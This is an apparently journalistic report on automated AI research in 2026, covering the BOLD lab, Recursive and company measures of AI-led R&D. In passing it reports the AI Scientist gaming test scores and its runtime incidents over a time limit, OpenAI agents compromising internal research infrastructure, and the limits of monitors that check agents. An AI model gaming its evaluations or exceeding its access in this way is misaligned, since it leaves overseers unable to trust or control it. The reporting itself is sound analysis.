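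Another objection is that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer. The design's safety would then depend on who controlled the system and what they connected it to. Using the system to check other AI systems avoids part of the first objection, since the checker wouldn't have to make discoveries as quickly as the agents. It would still have to judge actions that were based on ideas that people, and perhaps the checker itself, had never seen.

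## 2026: the national lab led from Oxford and the move of researchers into companies

In 2026 two new organisations began working on open-ended learning with much larger budgets than a university research group usually has. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) is publicly funded, with Foerster as its founding director, and promises to share its code. Recursive is a private company trying to build AI that improves itself. Its co-founders include Jeff Clune, a senior author of the AI Scientist, and Tim Rocktäschel, who is also one of BOLD's leaders.

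### Five groups in one lab

BOLD combines FLAIR with four other groups: Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL at Oxford, Rocktäschel's DARK and Laura Toni's LASP at University College London (UCL), and Antoine Cully's robotics group AIRL at Imperial College London. Ani Calinescu, an Oxford computer scientist, is also on the leadership team. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* describes the merger as a way to tackle questions too large for one professor's group.

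The British government originally planned to fund a single lab. In a press release of 4 March 2026, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, it offered up to £40 million over six years and named Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, as chair of the selection panel. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that ran the competition, published a funding call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, which gave universities until 31 March to apply and set interviews for 16 and 17 April. Applicants could choose their own topics as long as commercial AI labs weren't already pursuing them.

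On 23 June, UKRI announced two winners, BOLD and the SOFAIR Lab at UCL, and raised the total funding to as much as £60 million. SOFAIR will design new kinds of open-source model that run on widely available hardware. BOLD can receive up to £30 million over six years, according to *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a recruiting notice on the website of ELLIS, a European AI research network.

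Each lab initially gets about £8 million. Under the original call, this first stage provided up to £6 million for 18 months of research and up to £1.9 million to train at least ten doctoral students. The rest, which is most of the money, depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026, with a decision due by about the start of February 2027.

### Computing power

BOLD also has 3 million GPU hours on Isambard, a national supercomputer in Bristol. Spread over 18 months, that equals about 230 GPUs running day and night. The lab hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 20 times as many. The government can delay BOLD's work on the national machines if it needs them for something more urgent, such as a national crisis.

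The companies' promises are less definite. Nvidia says it has already given grants, computing and engineering help to the teams behind BOLD, and that it looks forward to continuing. The University of Oxford writes that AMD, a rival chipmaker, "will provide compute resources", but the AMD executive it quotes says only that the company "is exploring" such support under a memorandum of understanding. Neither company gives an amount, and Oxford gives none for the computing firm Nscale, which it also lists among BOLD's collaborators.

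### What BOLD plans to study

UKRI describes three areas of research: new learning algorithms, human-centred AI, and systems with bodies, such as robots. Jim Naismith, who heads Oxford's science division, said at the launch that BOLD would look for breakthroughs outside the current approach based on large language models. Iain Dunning of the trading firm Hudson River Trading, one of BOLD's allies, summarised its agenda as "moving beyond backpropagation, human-centric learning, and resource-agile systems".

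**Learning without backpropagation.** Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight in a neural network should change. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, so each layer's results must be kept in memory until it gets there. It also needs every operation in the network to have a usable slope. BOLD's announcements don't name a replacement, but the evolution strategies that FLAIR used to find learning algorithms are one existing alternative. They compare only final scores, so they need neither the stored results nor the slopes. But each trial produces only one score, while a single backward pass gives a direction of change for every weight, even in a network with billions of them.

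UKRI says BOLD will develop systems that can work alongside people. Foerster has worked on a version of this problem called zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it hasn't trained with. Agents that train only with each other can develop private conventions. For example, two programs playing a card game might learn that a hint about red cards means "discard your oldest card". They could win every game together but play badly with a person who doesn't know the convention.

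BOLD wants AI that can run without vast central data centres. Foerster argues that Britain can't win by outspending the largest technology companies and should look for more efficient ways to build AI. Wanting thousands of GPUs for this work is consistent with that aim, because a search that uses a lot of compute can find methods that need little, such as FLAIR's two-line improvement to PPO.

Robotics connects these aims because a robot has to act among people and may lack a fast connection to a data centre. Ntumba reports in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* that Cully's team will work on AI tools that could help robotics, engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery.

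The lab is too new for anyone to judge whether these research directions will work. Many earlier attempts to replace backpropagation have failed.

### Foerster's case for releasing code

UKRI's call required applicants to commit to making data and code "as open as possible", and Oxford describes open-source software and open science as part of BOLD's mandate. Foerster had argued for openness well before BOLD existed. When Cashin-Garbutt asked him in January 2025 how he kept his lab's methods safe, he acknowledged that someone could use them to do harm. His answer was to release everything, so that people working on cybersecurity could study the methods and prepare defences. He called this kind of collective effort "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term". He also dislikes the concentration of power in companies that keep their AI closed.

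The main objection is that attackers can download the code too, and nobody can take it back. Foerster's argument works best for software flaws, which defenders can find and repair if they can read the code. Someone who uses a good learning algorithm for a bad purpose isn't exploiting a flaw, so there may be nothing to repair. The society imagined by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, which shares even its dangerous discoveries, has a similar problem.

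Foerster also said in 2025 that his lab's algorithms could solve only the tasks they were trained on, unlike powerful generative systems with their own safety problems. That was a reasonable description of a better version of PPO, but it is less reassuring for BOLD, which aims to develop general learning methods that work in the real world. If BOLD also makes such methods much cheaper to run, the cost of computing will be less of a barrier to people who would misuse them.

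But openness has clear benefits, and the AI Scientist provides some of the best examples. Because its developers released the code, Beel and colleagues could test the first version on a new task, and Luo and colleagues could discover that the second version chose experiments by their test scores. The dispute over the time limit remains unsettled largely because the released logs don't include the run in question.

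The case for releasing small learning algorithms and the records behind published results is therefore strong. It is weaker for a capable research agent or a trained general-purpose model, which a lab could first let outside testers check for dangerous uses. The phrase "as open as possible" allows such a delay, and UKRI pairs it with "as secure as necessary" in its rules on international collaboration.

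### What BOLD has published about safety

In June the University of Oxford said that BOLD would develop systems that "can operate safely and effectively in the real world". But its launch report, UKRI's announcement and BOLD's recruiting notice don't describe how the lab will review risky experiments, decide what to release or respond to misuse. BOLD may have rules on these that it hasn't included in its publicity.

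The funding call required applicants to explain, in up to 500 words, the ethical issues raised by their work and how they would reduce harms such as "research misuse". The panel treated this as a secondary criterion, behind the quality of the research plan and the team. The winner also had to set up an independent advisory board, which would meet every three months and include people from industry, academia and the government's technology department. The call didn't require a specialist in AI safety.

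According to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), signed in February, the first round would assess a lab's vision and ability to lead a large programme, and the second would examine partnerships and responsible research "in more depth". That order made a quick start possible. UKRI's best opportunity to ask for a written policy on releases is therefore the assessment before it commits the remaining money, because it would have much less leverage afterwards.

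### Where the AI Scientist's authors went

Chris Lu left for OpenAI in October 2024, long before the *Nature* article appeared. Dharna and colleagues list Cong Lu and Clune at Recursive in 2026, but note that they did most of their work on the anecdote collection at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Clune also still lists both of those institutions.

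More of the AI Scientist's authors may have joined Recursive. The investment firm GV, formerly Google Ventures, helped lead Recursive's first announced funding round. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* mentions four employees who wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, but doesn't name them. Some of the AI Scientist's authors also worked on that paper, so they could be among the four.

Some researchers have also moved towards universities. Dharna and colleagues list Oxford as the affiliation of Joel Lehman, who developed novelty search with Kenneth Stanley. BOLD is trying to attract others by offering up to 12 fellowships with full academic freedom. The ELLIS notice's first example of a suitable applicant is someone who has spent a couple of years at a leading AI company and wants to "aim higher". The posts pay up to £84,663 and last 12 months, with possible extensions, so BOLD will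 probably have to rely more on freedom and computing power than on salary.

However, the government doesn't want to keep everyone in universities. UKRI expects BOLD to be "a breeding ground for commercial spin-outs", and both labs will support researchers who want to start companies. The government may therefore count a researcher who leaves with a useful idea as a success.

### Recursive

Recursive announced itself in May 2026 as Recursive Superintelligence. It had raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, although it had fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The amount raised is roughly 15 times the most that BOLD can receive from UKRI. The investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which are also working with the public lab.

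Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, is chief executive. Besides Clune and Rocktäschel, the other co-founders are Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. The Next Web (2026) reports that Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, is an adviser.

Recursive's aim is similar to the one behind the AI Scientist, but much larger. On its home page, the company argues that the fastest way to superintelligence is AI that repeatedly improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later. The Decoder reports that Rocktäschel borrows an idea from the writer Stanisław Lem, who imagined knowledge growing too fast for people to absorb.

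Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. By June it had set records on three benchmarks: training the best language model on a fixed budget, training a small model as quickly as possible, and writing faster programs for GPUs. A computer can score all three, which makes them much better suited to such a search than an open scientific question. In July Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run the system on Amazon's cloud (Amazon, 2026).

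In the autumn the company used the system, now called the Eureka Machine, to help build a language model for programming. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says a small team of people and agents made the model from scratch in under four months. Flint has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion for each token, so it can write more than 125 tokens a second on a laptop.

To make the model fit, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to store the weights less precisely. At 4 bits each, 40 billion weights take up about 20 gigabytes, compared with 80 at 16 bits. Contrary to common practice, the system also compressed the output layer. It then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the compressed model to imitate the original. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit model across the company's tests. This is a more practical product than the AI Scientist's papers, but people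 and agents worked on it together, so Flint's success alone doesn't show how much of the work the company has automated.

Anyone can download and adapt Flint, so the contrast with BOLD is not simply between an open public lab and a closed private company. Flint also serves one of BOLD's goals, since it runs without a data centre. But the release contains only the finished model and software for running it, not the Eureka Machine that helped create it.

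Rocktäschel's two roles also raise the question of whether BOLD's work will overlap with Recursive's, because UKRI wanted its labs to avoid areas that companies were already pursuing. BOLD's work on robots and alternatives to backpropagation may differ a good deal from Recursive's, but both organisations' plans centre on open-ended discovery. Professors often have companies, and the arrangement could help BOLD's results reach users. Oxford's launch report and UKRI's announcement don't mention Recursive or explain how the lab will handle ideas that would be valuable to both organisations.

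### Clune's reasons for building it

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers but thinks the likely benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, outweigh them. He also believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. As a further reason, he cites safety uses of open-ended search by people now at Recursive, including Rainbow Teaming, which Rocktäschel worked on, and Automated Capability Discovery, which Clune developed with Cong Lu and Shengran Hu to find surprising abilities and failures in AI models.

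The argument from inevitability is the hardest to assess. Even if someone will eventually build the technology, it still matters when that happens and how prepared everyone else is, and a new company with $650 million could affect both. Clune's presence is an advantage only if it makes Recursive or its competitors more careful than they would be without him. There is some reason to hope it will, since he wrote about the risks of open-ended systems six years before the company launched.

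Finding a model's weaknesses is a real safety use, but it is a much narrower task than keeping a self-improving system under control. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. He doesn't say which test results would make the company pause, or who outside it could check.

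## 2024 to 2026: does academic automated research speed up capabilities more than safety?

Clune's argument that self-improving AI is inevitable depends on what other people would do anyway, and so does any judgement of the Oxford lab's influence. A method that helps companies build stronger models barely accelerates capabilities if another group would have published it a month later, and a safety method likewise adds little if another group would soon have published it. The question is therefore how much sooner this research brings more capable systems, and how much sooner it helps people learn to make them safe, than if the researchers had worked on something else.

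Suppose a lab publishes a method that cuts training costs by 2%, and another group would have found it six months later (both numbers are invented). The lab's contribution is a 2% saving for six months, plus anything people built on the method in that time. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab hadn't published, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### Four routes of influence

Academic research can affect the strongest AI systems when companies adopt its methods, reuse its code or hire the people who did it, and when it changes expectations about what is possible. Each of these four routes would leave different evidence.

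| Route | Evidence that would show an effect |
|---|---|
| Methods | A company reports training a model with the method and compares it with the alternatives |
| Code | A company's system contains the released program or a modified version of it |
| People | A former lab member builds something at a company that colleagues couldn't soon have built without them |
| Expectations | Investors, managers or governments change their plans because of a result |

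Citations are weaker evidence than any of these, because a paper can cite a method just to explain why it uses another one.

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, invented the optimiser Muon. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which Muon also helped to train much larger models. Small, public experiments can therefore matter to the largest systems. There is less evidence that DiscoPOP has spread in this way. Hugging Face's library includes it, which makes it easy to try but doesn't show that any company has trained a product with it. Companies disclose little about their training methods, so the lack of reports doesn't prove much either.

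The AI Scientist's code is free to download, and outside researchers have used it to test the system. But the system relied on existing tools and ideas, such as Aider and AIDE's tree search. Zhao and colleagues also combined these two when they built their own research agents at Meta. A company could have built a similar pipeline from the same parts, so the released code probably only saved its users some time.

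Chris Lu joined OpenAI in October 2024. About a year later, the company set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It doesn't name the people responsible, and OpenAI could have hired others with similar skills, so the order of events is not evidence that the company needed Lu's Oxford experience to meet its goal.

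There is some direct evidence that this research affects expectations. When GV invested in Recursive, it highlighted employees who had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. But Recursive's founders had many other achievements, so the paper may not have changed GV's decision. Publicity can also make the results sound more conclusive than they are. In July 2026 the Vector Institute described the system built by Lu and colleagues as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also suggested that their results amount to a scaling law for scientific quality, although the evidence for that law is a set of scores from the Automated Reviewer.

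Higher expectations can also lead to more caution. OpenAI now argues that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. The AI Scientist may have contributed to that concern, but the companies' own experience with research agents is a more obvious cause.

### A benchmark for faster language-model training

Zhao and colleagues used the speedrun to test whether agents could reproduce advances that people had already made. Foerster is a co-author, but the paper lists him under Meta, so this is a company study rather than an Oxford one. Andrei Lupu, who helped lead Rainbow Teaming, is also a co-author, which shows that the same researchers can contribute to both safety testing and automating AI research.

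The competition's aim is to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of prediction error on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to just under 3. Zhao and colleagues turned 19 of the 20 improvements into tasks, leaving out one that came only from a software upgrade. In each task, an agent receives the program that held the record and tries to match the speed of the next one. It may also get a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in ordinary language, or a short paper. The score is

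share of speed-up recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

where t_old and t_new are the training times of the two human records and t_agent is the agent's time. For example, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that reached 28.8 minutes would recover 2.6 of the 6.5 minutes, or 40%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table gives the results with hints. Each figure is the best average from five ways of organising the search, so it somewhat overstates how well the models did.

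| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 26% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 34% | 31% |

More information didn't always help the models. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new to be in their training data. Adding an explanation of the tool to the prompt lowered o3-mini's score on that task from 10% to 6%.

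The agents also had trouble building on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini had to start each task from the program it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up and 20% of the second, but none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human program. This matters for claims about self-improvement, which requires each advance to be a sound basis for the next.

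Agents have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success on another test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. By June 2026 Recursive's system had set a record for training a small model quickly. Zhao and colleagues had written that agents faster than the human record-holders would be a step towards automated discovery, and this result is such a step. Neither result is a new score on the 19 original tasks, and such a score would be hard to interpret because newer models could have seen the winning programs in their training data.

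### Company figures on automated AI research

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from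 a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work reached level 5, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models both gathered the evidence and rated it. The percentage also doesn't directly measure speedup. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

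OpenAI measures effort instead. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. An agent's day may achieve much less or much more than a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

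METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress directly. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

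The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

People disagree about how to interpret such numbers. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic already met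 its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment.

Productivity figures are even harder to convert into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that a gain of about 40 times would far more than double progress, and that about 5 times would be enough if it meant people really worked that much faster. The observed gain is also uncertain. In May, METR (2026) had objected that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

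All these figures describe companies using their own models on their own code. They are good evidence that automated research can accelerate AI development, and so that the subject of the academic work matters, but they are not evidence that universities caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, before the DiscoPOP and AI Scientist papers came out. Companies were starting to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning at that time.

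### Arguments for a larger effect on capabilities

Automated AI research can advance capabilities unusually directly because it uses AI to study AI. A better method for training networks could help AI companies immediately, whereas a better method for designing batteries would help them only a little. The code is public, so any company can use it, including those that invest little in safety.

An automated search improves what it is scored on, so performance scores will mostly produce better performance. Zhao and colleagues reward faster training. DiscoGen's goals also concern performance and efficiency, although one of its areas, unlearning, can serve safety.

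The quality of the papers may matter less than it seems. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Mowshowitz argued that papers of medium quality mostly have negative value, except as practice for people who later write better ones. A commenter replied that most progress in machine learning comes from many small improvements, and that systems such as GPT-4 depend on them. The speedrun supports the commenter's view. Eleven of its 20 steps each cut the training time by less than 10%, but together the 20 steps made training about 15 times faster.

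However, each of those steps worked, which contestants could confirm by running the program. The AI Scientist's papers often contained errors that readers couldn't find without the code. Many unreliable improvements could slow researchers down, because somebody has to sort through them. This argument therefore applies more to systems that test ideas by running them, such as Recursive's, than to systems that aim to produce papers.

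### Arguments for a small effect

The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used newer language models, which came from companies. Those companies can use their newest models before anyone else, so they have little reason to wait for a university to show them what the models can do.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the surrounding program adds. When the agents had a single hint, making many separate attempts and keeping the best generally worked as well as more elaborate searches, but a branching search did best across all the tests. A well-designed surrounding program can help, but the agents still fell short of the human records.

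The difference in resources is also very large. The DiscoPOP search used about 400 GPU-hours. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which were only an evaluation, used at least 55,000. (Their reported average running time would imply about ten times as many.) At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents use more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, enough for 40 of the AI Scientist's papers at $15 each.

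Useful methods don't always require much computing power to find. Muon, for example, came from a competition in which each run takes minutes. But companies' greater computing power makes it more likely that they would soon have found such a method themselves. An academic lab probably has the most influence when it pursues ideas that companies have neglected. BOLD's funding terms push it toward such ideas, which could make both the benefits and the harms of its work larger than those of work that companies would have done anyway.

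### Arguments for a net safety benefit

The AI Scientist's developers published its runtime incidents in August 2024, when the system was too weak to do much damage. A company that kept a similar system private might not have reported them or let outsiders look for more faults. Some open-ended methods, such as Rainbow Teaming, also help safety directly.

An early warning helps only if people act on it. The developers did so to some extent by telling the model about the time limit in the later version. But in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used to run training code, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The warnings from 2024 either hadn't reached the people who designed that infrastructure or hadn't been enough. Before crediting the AI Scientist with a large benefit, one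 would want a company to say that the 2024 incidents led it to add a particular safeguard.

Safety research by companies also weakens the case that academic work was necessary. Anthropic's automated alignment studies used its own models and could have happened without the AI Scientist. The academic work may have made such projects easier to imagine or justify, but that is hard to test.

### DiscoPOP fits both labels

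DiscoPOP shows why it is difficult to sort research into capabilities and safety. It trains a language model to favour some answers over others, so its effect depends on which answers the raters preferred. The same code would make the model safer if they preferred polite refusals to dangerous requests, but more dangerous if they preferred detailed help.

Lu and colleagues mostly tested whether the model became more useful in general, not whether it became more honest or harder to misuse. The results are better evidence of a capability gain than of a safety gain, and the capability gain was small. DPO and several similar losses already existed, so a company without DiscoPOP would have lost little.

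The search procedure may matter more than the formula. The lab later reused the procedure for reinforcement learning algorithms, and Anthropic's agents followed a broadly similar cycle of proposing and testing methods to reduce deception and flattery. Whether this kind of cycle advances capabilities or safety depends on the test people choose.

### Does automation have to favour capabilities?

A simple model helps to show what the answer depends on. Suppose agents can do a share a of the work in a field, and do it k times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before. The field as a whole speeds up by a factor of

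1 / (1 − a + a/k)

If agents speed up the work they can do tenfold, and they can do 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of safety research, capabilities research goes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times. If the two shares were swapped, safety research would speed up more. Automation therefore favours whichever field has the larger share of work that agents can speed up.

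Human judgement is one such limit, and it probably holds back safety research more than capabilities research. Agents have done well on safety problems with good tests, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that many of the most important questions have no such tests. Checking what agents do is already a bottleneck. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity for further analysis each week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

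Limited computing power probably holds back capabilities research more than safety research. Agents can write code for a large training run in minutes, but the hardware still determines how long the run takes. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models. If so, automated research could help safety more, at least on problems that researchers can test on small models. Nobody has measured how much it speeds up each, so the overall balance is unknown.

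Companies also decide where to use their agents. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing went to safety, depending on the type of research. These shares understate the effort if safety work needs less computing, but they also show room to shift resources. An academic lab has the same choice on a smaller scale and could, for example, give DiscoGen more tasks that reward honesty or resistance to misuse.

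Restricting one kind of work may just move resources to another. In August, OpenAI limited the use of its Astra models to more secure environments because of their possible cyber abilities. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models. Some of that could have been used for safety research, but OpenAI describes it mainly as training and experiments with other models.

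Even an equal speed-up would not be neutral, because some safeguards don't depend on research. Suppose a dangerous system is six years away, the research needed to control it would take five, and governments need three years to pass and enforce a law. If both kinds of research go three times as fast, the system arrives in two years and the means of controlling it in 20 months, but the law still takes three years, so it comes a year after the system.

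People who expect automation to help safety may still want it to go more slowly. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher could also be an alignment researcher, but that the company can't assume safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He thinks AI that improves itself without human help could be less than a year away, and expects such a rapid change to go badly unless companies stop or something slows them down.
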